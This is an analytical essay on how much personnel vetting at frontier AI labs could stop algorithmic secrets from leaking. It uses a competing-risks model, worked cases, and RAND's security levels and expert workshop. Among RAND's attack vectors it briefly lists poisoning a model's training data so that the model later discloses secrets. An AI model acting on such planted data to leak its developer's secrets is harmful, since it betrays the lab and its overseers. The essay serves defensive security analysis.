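# How much of the loss of AI algorithmic secrets staff vetting could prevent

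## What vetting is and how know-how leaves an AI lab

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has methods that its competitors lack and that both competitors and foreign governments want. Vetting means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before they get access to secrets, and sometimes again afterwards. Governments have long vetted weapons scientists and intelligence officers, and AI companies now vet their staff too. How well vetting protects secrets depends on how they get out, which quite often happens without a spy.

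### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insight" for a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The term excludes model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), raw data and public knowledge. According to the study, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer one year behind on methods would need about three times the computing power to keep up.

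Some insights can be explained in a sentence. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer with a fixed computing budget should train a smaller model on more data than was then customary. Anyone who had heard that a year earlier could have used it without taking any files. A complete training pipeline is the software that prepares the data, spreads the training across many chips and keeps the run stable. It can take tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to memorize. Someone stealing the whole pipeline would need the files, and a rival who hires one of the engineers gets only the part that engineer understood.

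Weights are easier to confine than either. They form one very large file, which a lab can keep on guarded servers and off laptops, and its size makes it hard to smuggle out through a low-bandwidth channel. Insights sit in code, design documents, chat logs, slides and people's memories, and engineers can't do their jobs without them. A diagram on a whiteboard may be enough to reveal one. Some of the know-how is tacit knowledge, skill that people have never written down and often couldn't, and it leaves when they leave. The most valuable insights are not always the hardest to steal. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

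### What the checks examine

An ordinary background check confirms applicants' identity, their right to work, and the jobs and degrees they list. It usually covers criminal records and sometimes credit history. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it expects to remain a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and warned that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. The company says it runs strict personnel vetting and monitors for insider risk. Anthropic recruited for 33 insider-threat positions in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from 9, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that cites the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs.

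The law limits how private employers can investigate candidates. In California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, a company that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies don't want to show candidates a counterintelligence assessment. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists personnel vetting as one kind of help that US agencies may offer AI companies, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) describes how the government could then keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation.

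A US government clearance investigation goes much deeper. It runs roughly like this:

1. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on past addresses, jobs, relatives, travel, debts and brushes with the law.
2. Investigators compare the answers with records and interview people who know the applicant.
3. An adjudicator, an official with training in weighing such files, judges the whole against 13 headings and grants or refuses eligibility.
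4. The government can reopen the question later if something worrying comes to light.

The 13 headings come from the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), the common standard for US clearances. Three concern a person's attachment to the United States or to other countries, one covers finances, and most of the rest cover conduct, including alcohol, drugs, crime, honesty and past handling of protected information.

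When an applicant has relatives or other contacts abroad, the adjudicator has to consider whether those contacts create a heightened risk that someone could manipulate, pressure or coerce the applicant. That depends partly on whether the country is known to target American secrets. Failing to report a foreign contact also counts against the applicant, while deep and long-standing ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour.

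The adjudicator decides whether the applicant is an "acceptable security risk", the term used in the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Throughout, the adjudicator is judging whether the applicant is likely to betray a trust. According to the guidelines, "there is no positive test for allegiance", so officials look for warning signs and rely heavily on the applicant to supply the facts. Because they also weigh discretion, they may reject some careless talkers as well as potential spies. They do not assess whether the applicant will later take a better offer from another American company, or whether another lab is close to the same idea.

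Vetting is also only one part of a clearance regime, which gives staff continuing duties to share secrets only with those who need them, report foreign contacts and submit papers for review. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list relationship reporting, travel rules and publication review among the measures a lab would need against a capable foreign intelligence service, and call for cleared personnel only at the next security level. They treat compartmentalisation as the central measure, dividing secrets so that each person can reach only the part their work needs. If a lab adopted all these measures and its leaks stopped, the background checks might have contributed little.

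### The routes out

| Route | What happens | Does anyone mean to take the secret? | Is it legal? | Is an employee involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted or recruited insider | An adversary grooms an agent for a job at the lab, or bribes or threatens someone already there | Yes | No | Yes, knowingly |
| Self-motivated thief | An employee copies files for personal gain or a cause | Yes | No | Yes, knowingly |
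| Hacking and bugging | An intruder breaks into accounts or devices, or records meetings | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Job move | A researcher joins another developer and works with what they know | Usually not | Usually, if they disclose no trade secrets | Yes |
| Casual conversation | An employee tells a friend or fellow researcher too much | No | It may breach a contract | Yes, carelessly |
| Elicitation | A questioner steers a friendly chat towards a secret | Yes, but only the questioner | Often not, for the questioner | Yes, unwittingly |
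| Publication | The lab or its staff release a paper, a talk or code | No | Yes | Yes, openly |
| Inference from a product | Outsiders study what a released model does, how fast and at what price | They mean to learn, without entering the lab | Mostly, though it may breach terms of use | No |
| Independent rediscovery | Another group finds the same insight by its own work | No | Yes | No |

Vetting works directly against disloyal insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who knowingly pass secrets on, whether an intelligence service planted them or they decided to do it on their own. It can also help against bugging when the person who plants the device works at the lab. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports. Vetting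 does nothing to stop know-how from getting out through papers and products, or to stop others from rediscovering it.

Theft and a job move are hard to tell apart in practice. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, reports that employers in recent AI disputes have often alleged that someone took trade secrets in their last days at work, hid the copying and went straight to a competitor. Someone else might make the same move without copying anything and still take much of the same knowledge with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary.

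In elicitation, the questioner intends to steal, but the employee is loyal and thinks the conversation is about something else, so a background check would find no disloyalty. The remaining routes, from job moves to rediscovery, are best called ordinary diffusion, the spread of know-how without any intent to steal.

### A rival down the road and a foreign state

The harm from losing an AI secret depends on who receives it, though arguments about AI secrets often treat every loss alike. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal to bring in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). His departure is a commercial blow to Google, but for a US official worried about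 China, an American researcher's know-how has moved from one American company to another, and there is no reason for a clearance investigation to prevent that.

The useful measure is lead time, meaning how long a developer has an insight before a given rival or state has it too. The same insight can have a lead time of three months over a domestic competitor and eighteen months over a foreign state. Vetting might help protect the lead over the foreign state even if it does little to protect the lead over the competitor.

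The two losses are connected, though, because know-how can reach a foreign state through the domestic rival. If a researcher takes a method to a second lab with weaker security, a foreign service can steal it there instead. The second lab may also publish the method, build it into a product that anyone can study, or lose one of its own researchers to a company abroad. The first lab's vetting can't prevent any of these further losses.

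In a hypothetical case, four labs hold the same insight, and each independently has a 10% chance of losing it to a particular state within a year. The chance that at least one lab loses it is about 34%. If one lab's vetting reduced its own risk to zero, the chance would still be about 27%.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it at once, whereas someone who steals a training method needs chips, data and engineers to exploit it, but can then use it in every later model. A thief without those resources can sell the method to someone who has them, which gives a foreign state another indirect way to get it.

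Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, even if nobody in that country ever hears of it. Applied broadly to AI, such a rule would affect a large part of the workforce. According to figures that Just Security cites, roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, with the closest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Barring foreigners outright could weaken secrecy, because researchers who leave for China take their tacit knowledge with them.

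### Two views of what vetting is worth

Supporters of strict vetting start from the worst case, in which a single disloyal insider with broad access hands over code, documents and research plans together. They conclude that a lab has to know whom it is letting in. By 2024 they were calling for state-grade security at AI labs. They argued that American labs were heading for algorithmic advances worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power, and that a rival state would have to steal these because the labs had largely stopped publishing. Thousands of employees might know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but only dozens would need the details, and a lab could vet and closely watch a few dozen people. Supporters pointed out that quantitative trading firms already keep secrets that someone could reveal in an hour's conversation. They accepted that strict security would slow research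 somewhat, but thought this was better than losing the lead.

Even then, the leaks could be explained without spies. The same argument included complaints that researchers gossiped at San Francisco parties, that anyone could look through office windows, and that a Chinese company could easily hire someone who knew everything. Part of the argument is now out of date, because labs did very little background checking in 2024 and now at least say they do a lot.

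The opposing view is that more know-how leaves by routes vetting doesn't cover. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers changing employers so often that frontier AI is more like "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" than a set of isolated rivals. Products also reveal what works. Once one company had released a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, every competitor knew that the idea worked. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, so spying on them makes little difference. People who take this view tend to add that heavy vetting slows hiring and leads foreign researchers to go elsewhere.

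The specialists RAND consulted ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat, but they meant careless talk by loyal employees as well as recruited spies. Their ranking therefore doesn't settle how much of the loss vetting could prevent.

Much probably depends on the kind of insight. Gossip and products quickly spread the outline of a method, and for something like the Chinchilla rule, the outline is nearly all a rival needs. They are much less likely to spread the tens of thousands of lines of code that make a training pipeline run, so stealing that code could save a rival months. The damage a disloyal insider does is the lead time the lab would otherwise have kept. If the rival would have worked out the stolen method four days later anyway, the lab loses four days of its lead.

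## A simple model of how much loss vetting could remove

The lead time a lab gains by keeping out a disloyal insider depends on how soon the same insight would have escaped some other way. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. In an early example from the 18th century, Daniel Bernoulli calculated how many more people would reach each age if nobody died of smallpox. *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks* (Birnbaum, 1979) reproduces his tables. Of 1,300 newborns, about 96 died of smallpox by the age of 20. Without smallpox, only about 80 more would have been alive at 20, because something else would have killed the other 16. Similarly, a secret protected from a spy may still be lost through a departing engineer or a rival's own research.

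### The formula

Suppose each route has a fixed rate, which is roughly the chance in any month that the insight gets out that way. At a rate of 1/24, an insight with only one route out would stay secret for 24 months on average. Because the rate never changes, an insight that has lasted two years is as likely to leak next month as one from last week. Suppose also that the routes are independent, so that closing one has no effect on the others. The formula then takes four steps:

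1. Write Λ for the sum of all the rates, which Birnbaum proves is the overall rate when the risks are independent. The chance that the insight is still secret after t months is exp(−Λt), and the expected lead time is 1/Λ.
2. Write s for the share of Λ that comes from disloyal insiders. Their rate is then sΛ.
3. Write e for the fraction of the insider risk that vetting removes. Vetting takes esΛ off the total and leaves Λ(1 − es).
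4. The new lead time is 1/[Λ(1 − es)], which is the old one divided by (1 − es). The proportional gain is therefore 1/(1 − es) − 1, or **es/(1 − es)**.

When es is small, the gain is close to es. For example, if insiders account for a tenth of the total rate and vetting halves the insider rate, the lab keeps its insights about 5% longer.

The fraction e is itself a product of three things:

**e = coverage × detection × (1 − displacement)**

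Coverage is the share of the insider risk that comes from people the lab vets. Contractors, suppliers' staff and employees who joined before the checks began may all go unvetted. Detection is the share of disloyal insiders among those vetted whom the checks catch in time. The records of past spies are the best guide to this share. Displacement is the share of blocked thefts for which the adversary gets the secrets another way, such as by hacking.

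With 80% coverage, 50% detection and 25% displacement, e is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3. Because the terms multiply, a lab can't make up for a weak one just by perfecting another. Even perfect detection would raise e only to 0.6.

### Two worked cases

The rates below are illustrative round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Nobody has measured them. Each is in units of 1/24 per month. Case A covers how long the lab keeps an insight from every rival. Case B covers how long it keeps the insight from one foreign state, which can get it only by rediscovery, hacking or a disloyal insider.

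| | Case A: any rival | Case B: one foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | 2 | 1 |
| Job moves and talk | 2 | 0 |
| Papers and products | 1 | 0 |
| Hacking | 1 | 1 |
| Disloyal insiders | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 |
| Expected lead time | 3.4 months | 8 months |
| With vetting at e = 0.3 | 3.6 months (+4.5%) | 8.9 months (+11%) |
| With no disloyal insiders | 4 months (+17%) | 12 months (+50%) |

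In Case A the total rate is 7/24 a month, so the expected lead is 24/7, or 3.4 months. Insiders account for a seventh of the risk. Vetting at e = 0.3 adds less than five days to the lead, and removing every disloyal insider would add about two and a half weeks.

In Case B, the same vetting adds almost a month, and removing every insider adds four months. The insiders matter more than in Case A, although they are no more active, because the state has fewer other ways to get the insight.

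Case B favors vetting, though, because it leaves out anything the state learns from papers, from products or through a domestic rival. It also ignores obsolescence, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that newer methods may supersede an insight before anyone else finds it. Adding one unit for either of these cuts the useful lead from 8 months to 6, and the most that vetting could add from 50% to 33%.

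### Leaks, value and months of lead

People who disagree about how much insiders matter may be measuring different things. In Case A, disloyal insiders cause 14% of first leaks. That share counts a photographed slide and a stolen code base as one leak each.

The insiders' share of the value lost depends on how much the rival gets each time. If insiders and hackers each take a whole working recipe, and every other route brings a quarter of one, the insiders' share is 1 in 3.25, or 31%. Neither percentage measures how much longer the lab would keep its lead without insiders, which is 17% longer in Case A.

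In Case A, when an insider steals an insight, the lab loses an average of four months of lead, the time the insight would otherwise have stayed secret. Insiders steal one insight in seven, so the average loss per insight is 4/7 of a month.

Removing a cause can gain much less time, in percentage terms, than the cause's share of events. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated*, noted that cancer caused nearly 18% of American deaths, but found that eliminating it would have added only about 3% to male life expectancy, or 2.3 years at 1964 death rates. Many of the people saved would have been old enough to die of heart disease fairly soon. The constant-rate formula would have given a gain of 22%, because it ignores the rise in death rates with age.

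The risk to a secret probably also rises with age, because more staff learn the method and rivals working on the same problem get closer to it. Suppose a rival is certain to rediscover an insight after exactly six months, and the only other risk is from insiders, at 1/24 a month. Removing the insider risk lengthens the expected lead from 5.3 months to 6, a gain of 13%. If rediscovery instead came at a constant rate, after six months on average, the gain would be 25%. Where the risk rises over time, the formula overstates what vetting can do.

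Removing one route usually delays a loss rather than preventing it. In Case B, the state has a 95% chance of getting the insight within two years, and still has an 86% chance if there are no disloyal insiders. Given long enough, the chance approaches 100% either way. The delay prevents the loss only if the insight goes out of date first. With one unit of obsolescence in Case B, removing the disloyal insiders lowers the chance that the state ever gets the insight while it is useful from 75% to 67%.

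A delay can still be valuable, especially for long-lived secrets. Suppose two insights each have a 1/24 chance per month of leaking through an insider. Without insider leaks, rivals would get the first in about a month and the second in about two years. Removing the insider risk therefore extends the lab's lead by about a day on the first and about a year on the second. If a lab can vet only a few dozen people thoroughly, it should probably start with those who know the long-lived secrets.

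### When a blocked thief finds another way

Displacement is the hardest part of e to estimate. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals took cloned cards to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection and made more purchases by phone or online, where nobody checks the card. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that the banks had not foreseen how quickly this would happen. They describe a cycle in which attackers use the easiest weakness to exploit, defenders fix it, and attackers move to the next.

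Ordinary crime often doesn't move like this. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. Evaluators looked for displacement in 572 instances and found it in 26% of them. In 27%, crime fell in places or ways that the project hadn't targeted. The 26% isn't comparable to the 25% in the example above, because it measures how often evaluators saw any displacement, not how much of the crime moved. In the 13 studies that allowed a full comparison, less crime moved, on average, than the projects prevented.

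Whether a thief blocked by vetting tries another method depends largely on how determined they are. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one tightens its security, whereas career criminals will look for new targets and learn new skills. An engineer who would have copied files to impress a new employer is probably more like the shoplifter, and is unlikely to hire hackers after failing a background check. A foreign intelligence service already employs hackers and people who plant bugs, so it could use them instead if vetting kept its recruits out.

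Terrorism may be a better comparison for a state. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review that found the same pattern. More airport security led to about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per unit of time, and its effect on total attacks was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the total fell.

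If a foreign state could replace three-quarters of the thefts that vetting blocks, e would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The gain in Case B would then be about 3%, or eight days, instead of the 11% under the original assumption.

### Whole recipes and fragments

So far the model has treated an insight as something a rival either has or lacks. That is reasonable for the Chinchilla rule, but much less so for a training pipeline. An insider with broad access can take the whole pipeline at once. Ordinary diffusion usually gives a rival only fragments, and a rival that rediscovers the main idea still has to build the rest.

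The formula can handle this if the secret is defined as the whole working recipe. Suppose rediscovery, job moves, talk, papers and products deliver the complete recipe at only a quarter of the rates in the table, while insiders and hackers deliver it at the full rate. The total in Case A falls from 7 units to 3.25, and the expected lead rises to 7.4 months. Vetting at e = 0.3 adds 10% to that lead, and removing every disloyal insider adds 44%. In Case B the gains are 15% and 80%. This is a much better argument for vetting than any count of leaks, and it means Case A's original 4.5% is too low for large engineering systems.

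However, stolen code may be worth less than it looks, even to a rival with plenty of chips and engineers. It may need a lot of work before it runs on the rival's computers, and the people who know why it is written that way have stayed at the original lab. A rival that hires engineers from three different teams may be able to piece together most of the recipe from what each one knows, and will have people who understand it.

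### Routes that affect each other

In reality, the routes by which secrets are lost aren't independent. A method that hundreds of employees use and every competitor wants is attractive to thieves, and also likely to spread without them. If insiders mostly steal secrets like this, vetting helps less than the formula predicts, because those secrets would soon have spread anyway. Similarly, Keyfitz thought people saved from cancer would be more prone to other illnesses, so he treated his estimates as upper limits.

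A foreign service might instead steal mainly secrets that would otherwise have lasted for years, because it has the most reason to recruit an insider when it can't get the insight from papers or its own researchers. In that case, vetting would prevent more of the loss than the formula predicts.

Leak records alone aren't enough to work out how much loss vetting could remove. Birnbaum shows that data on when each life ended, and from what cause, can't be used to determine what would happen if one cause disappeared, unless the risks are independent or the analyst knows more about how they are linked. Likewise, even with a complete log of how every AI secret got out, we couldn't tell how long the stolen ones would have stayed secret if they hadn't been stolen.

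Sometimes one route depends on another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that real operations typically chain several methods. If hackers need an employee to plug in a device, keeping that employee out also stops the hack. Suppose half of the hacking in Case B needs inside help. Insiders would then be involved in half of the total risk, rather than the third shown in the table, and removing them all would double the lab's lead from 8 months to 16.

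Vetting also helps a lab more if the lab has already closed other routes. *An integrated approach to cause-of-death analysis* (Beltran-Sanchez, Preston and Canudas-Romo) found that Americans lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, even though cancer mortality had declined. People saved from cancer live longer when other causes of death have receded, and the same logic applies in the model. If the lab in Case A blocked all hacking and gave nothing away in papers or products, removing its disloyal insiders would increase its lead by 25% instead of 17%. This favours vetting as part of a full clearance regime over vetting alone.

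### Deterrence and costs

Vetting may deter some thieves it would not have caught. *Testing a rational choice model*, a statistical study of aircraft hijackings, found that new attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Suppose vetting deters 30% of the would-be thieves it covers and catches half of the rest. It then stops 65% of them, and e rises from 0.3 to 0.39. The gain becomes about 6% in Case A and 15% in Case B.

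Vetting at a lab probably deters people less than screening at an airport does. A hijacker needs a weapon, which a metal detector can find, and risks prison if caught. A planted applicant with a clean history may have nothing for investigators to find, and someone who fails a company's background check usually only loses the job offer.

Vetting also has to be worth its cost. Suppose a month of lead is worth $100 million. Disloyal insiders in Case A then cost the lab about $57 million per insight, and vetting at e = 0.3 recovers about $15 million of that. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, a standard tool in security economics, a firm should generally spend no more than 37% of its expected loss from a breach (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2007). That limit would be $21 million here, so a lab could stay under it and still spend more on vetting than it recovered.

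The Gordon-Loeb model includes only the defender's choices. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) also models the attacker's choices, and concludes that leaving them out underestimates how much a prudent defender needs to invest. A lab with a determined adversary therefore has reason to spend more on security overall, though not necessarily on vetting.

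Böhme and Moore argue that a defender who doesn't know where the next attack will come from can sensibly start with fewer protections and add others once attackers reveal the weak points. In their example, the defender starts with 9 defences instead of 12, and the return on its security spending rises from 31% to 53%. But each successful attack in the example costs only $25,000, on an asset worth $1 million. Waiting to see what thieves do is much riskier for a lab, because one theft can remove all the remaining lead an insight gives it, and the lab may never find out.

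Heavy vetting may also make other losses more likely. In Case A, vetting at e = 0.3 removes 0.3 units of risk. The lab would gain nothing if vetting also annoyed so many people into joining competitors that losses through job moves and talk rose by 15%, from 2 units to 2.3. In Case B, the benefit would disappear if a researcher left for the foreign state and took the insight along once every 80 months on average.

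Vetting can also shrink the pool of people a lab can hire, which may slow its research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list government-standard vetting among the measures likely to reshape how a lab operates. The number of insights a lab has to itself is roughly the number it discovers each month multiplied by how many months it keeps each one secret. Vetting divides this lead time by (1 − es), so the gain is canceled if discovery slows by the fraction es, which is about 4% in Case A and 10% in Case B. Those slowdowns equal roughly two and five weeks of lost research a year.

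## What security experts judge to be the main routes of loss

The rates in the model above are invented, because no lab publishes a count of its leaks. The nearest substitute is the judgement of people who protect secrets for a living. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected many such judgements for their July 2026 RAND study, and their findings offer some support to both sides of the dispute over vetting.

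### How RAND asked

The study centred on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists took part, ten in person and ten by working through the material separately. Two weeks beforehand, they received a worksheet with questions about which attack methods were feasible and which defences would work. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later asked for comments on a draft.

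Most of the twenty experts came from security. Four were security engineers, four had led security teams, three knew hardware, and three specialised in human intelligence (getting secrets by recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people). Only one was listed under AI research.

The experts gave yes-or-no answers on feasibility. The team turned the totals into scores from 1 to 5 for each of five levels of attacker. It then compared these scores with the perceived strength of the defences to see where the proposed protections were too weak or excessive. The published study describes the pattern in words but doesn't give the score for each route.

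It lists 44 methods of attack, or "attack vectors". Of these, 38 come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND's equivalent study of weights. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation, spying on a building from outside, planting recorders inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away. Most of these six work much better for stealing a short idea than a huge file of weights.

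### The human routes one by one

Human intelligence, the experts' top concern, accounts for seven of the 44 vectors. It includes accidental disclosures by loyal employees, so vetting can address only part of it.

**Bribery and pressure.** An adversary can pay an employee, win over one who is angry with the company, or start a romantic relationship with one. It can also ask an employee for a small favour that seems harmless, then claim the favour was a serious offence and threaten to report it. Vetting can help, since it may reveal debts or a record of dishonesty. However, grievances and debts often arise after a person is hired, so a single check at the start misses them.

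In **candidate placement**, the adversary trains its own agent and helps them become a strong applicant. This is expensive but highly effective, and the agent may have started training long before anyone chose the target. Vetting fits this route best, but this is also where the adversary has the most reason to prepare for it. A false name or an invented degree is fairly easy to catch, but a real scientist with a real degree who reports to a foreign service is much harder to detect.

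The experts judged that even the weakest attackers, meaning one person with a few days and up to $1,000, could feasibly obtain secrets through former employees. They said the same of exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tricking staff into granting access, and tampering with the outside software a lab uses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to human and process failures at the company, since none of these routes needs much skill.

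Vetting does little to prevent losses through former employees. They may have been honest when hired and may still be, and California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements that would keep them from joining a competitor. The study instead recommends confidentiality agreements, screening people as they leave, and telling them clearly what they may not share. These measures will stop people from taking documents and probably make them more careful about sharing specifics, but engineers will still remember which approaches failed.

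**Elicitation** is drawing secrets out of someone through a conversation that feels like collaboration between colleagues, whether at a poster session, over dinner or in an online forum. AI researchers are easy targets because their field values open discussion and they often aren't sure which technical details are secret. Vetting might keep out a few people with a history of indiscretion, but training would prevent much more of this loss.

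Some secrets can leak without a conversation, because people can read them off screens and desks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which hired testers tried to get sensitive information this way at 46 companies. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

### Where vetting enters the defences

The study pairs each level of attacker with a level of security meant to stop it. The security levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 4 also does everything in levels 1 to 3. The table shows some of the measures that concern staff.

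| Level | Attacker | Budget | What the level adds for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur, for several days | $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| 2 | One professional hacker, for several weeks | $10,000 | Security training, exit procedures, informal need-to-know sharing |
| 3 | Ten professionals, for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Background screening for relevant new hires, monitoring of unusual behaviour, formal compartments |
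| 4 | A hundred specialists with state backing, for a year | $10 million | Travel limits, reporting of relationships, review of publications, two-person access |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with state backing, for years | $1 billion | Cleared personnel, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Ordinary screening therefore first appears at level 3, and government clearance or an equivalent only at level 5. Level 4, which does not include clearances, is meant to stop most standard operations by the leading intelligence services. Its main defence against planted staff is compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call clearance a "more direct (though still imperfect)" defence against planted staff.

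A lab can't clear people on its own, and building up a supply of cleared staff takes years. These constraints are enough to justify putting clearance last, so the order doesn't show which measures work best. Still, a lab that followed the benchmarks would review its researchers' papers and restrict their holidays before it asked the government to investigate any of them.

### Dr. Chen's question

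Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how compartments work with an imaginary company. One of its teams has developed a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Dr. Chen works on another team, which chooses training data, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. What happens next depends on the company's security:

- **No protection.** A colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop.
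- **Level 1.** The company encrypts and logs its messages, but anyone who can log in can still read the whole recipe.
- **Level 2.** Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's lead. The lead sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data and keeps back the recipe, which she doesn't need.
- **Level 3.** The two teams are now formal compartments with codenames. A researcher on the recipe team writes a cleaned-up summary and sends it through a logged channel, and the system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything before.
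- **Level 4.** Two people must approve the request. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Dr. Chen's copy, and her computer applies the same export restrictions to any document she bases on it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so someone who took over all her team's servers would learn nothing about the recipe from them.
- **Level 5.** Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people hand it over on a physical drive.

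From level 2 onwards, Dr. Chen's loyalty makes little difference to the recipe's security. Only the summary can leak through her, whether she talks too much at a party, a foreign service pays her, someone hacks her account, or she joins a competitor. Vetting her would have reduced only one of these risks.

Compartments do much less about the recipe team, whose members still know the recipe and can talk, resign or sell it. But they keep that group small, which makes it practical to vet its members thoroughly. Compartments also have drawbacks. Whoever writes the summary has to guess what Dr. Chen needs, and she will never notice something in the recipe that her own team could have improved. According to the study, AI researchers often have to combine insights from several areas, which makes strict separation especially difficult.

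### Is it the vetting or the rules?

Supporters of clearances have a good reply to the point about careless talk, which is that the duties attached to a clearance apply to loyal people too. An engineer who has been briefed on elicitation is more likely to notice when a friendly stranger keeps returning to the same question. Someone who reviews conference slides in advance can remove a secret before it is presented.

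Any reduction in careless leaks would come almost entirely from the rules staff must follow, not from vetting. A perfectly loyal researcher who has been thoroughly investigated may still explain a method over drinks, and training or a publication review has some chance of preventing that. Most of these duties can be written into an employment contract, and RAND's benchmarks introduce all of them before clearance: training at level 2, and travel rules, relationship reporting and publication review at level 4.

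The comparison is roughly reversed for a planted agent. The first lab at least has a chance of not hiring them, while the second has to rely on compartments, monitoring and luck, because a spy won't disclose their handler on the relationship form.

Vetting and the rules also support each other somewhat. An undeclared trip or relative is easier to spot when an investigator has already established what the person's life looks like. Losing a clearance can shut someone out of a whole field of government work, whereas a lab can fire or sue them. So some of the rules probably work better on vetted people, though the study doesn't measure how much better.

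In the last section's arithmetic, a reduction in careless leaks lowers the rate of loss through job moves and talk. It shouldn't count towards e, the fraction of insider risk that vetting removes. In Case A, rules that cut losses through job moves and talk by 15% would lengthen the lead by as much as vetting at e = 0.3, so crediting vetting with both effects would double its apparent value.

### What strict vetting costs

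The experts argued most about whether the secrets were worth the cost of protecting them. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive. Level 3 already noticeably constrains how people work, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation operates.

One drawback of vetting is that a standard government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). If a researcher waited a year for a clearance, the shorter-lived secrets it was meant to protect could easily stop being secret in the meantime.

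Foreign staff are the larger problem. According to a count cited by Just Security, 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. RAND's level 5 would limit the most sensitive insights to people within one country's clearance system and rule out routinely sharing them with foreign nationals. Some of these researchers have become US citizens and could apply for clearance. The rest would have to move to other work or take jobs elsewhere.

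In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls after about two and a half weeks. The order covered models, not training methods, but it shows how a rule based on nationality can suddenly stop loyal employees from working.

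Just Security presents vetting as the way to avoid bans based on nationality. US rules on defense exports already let some companies screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, instead of excluding everyone with a given passport. Most staff would then need only basic checks. But a lab would still need an individual licence before a Chinese national could work with controlled technology, and US policy is to refuse licences for military technical data.

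Vetting can either drive foreign researchers out or let them stay. A graded check based on contacts and conduct does much less harm than a citizenship rule, although researchers who have to account for every call to their parents may see little difference between the two.

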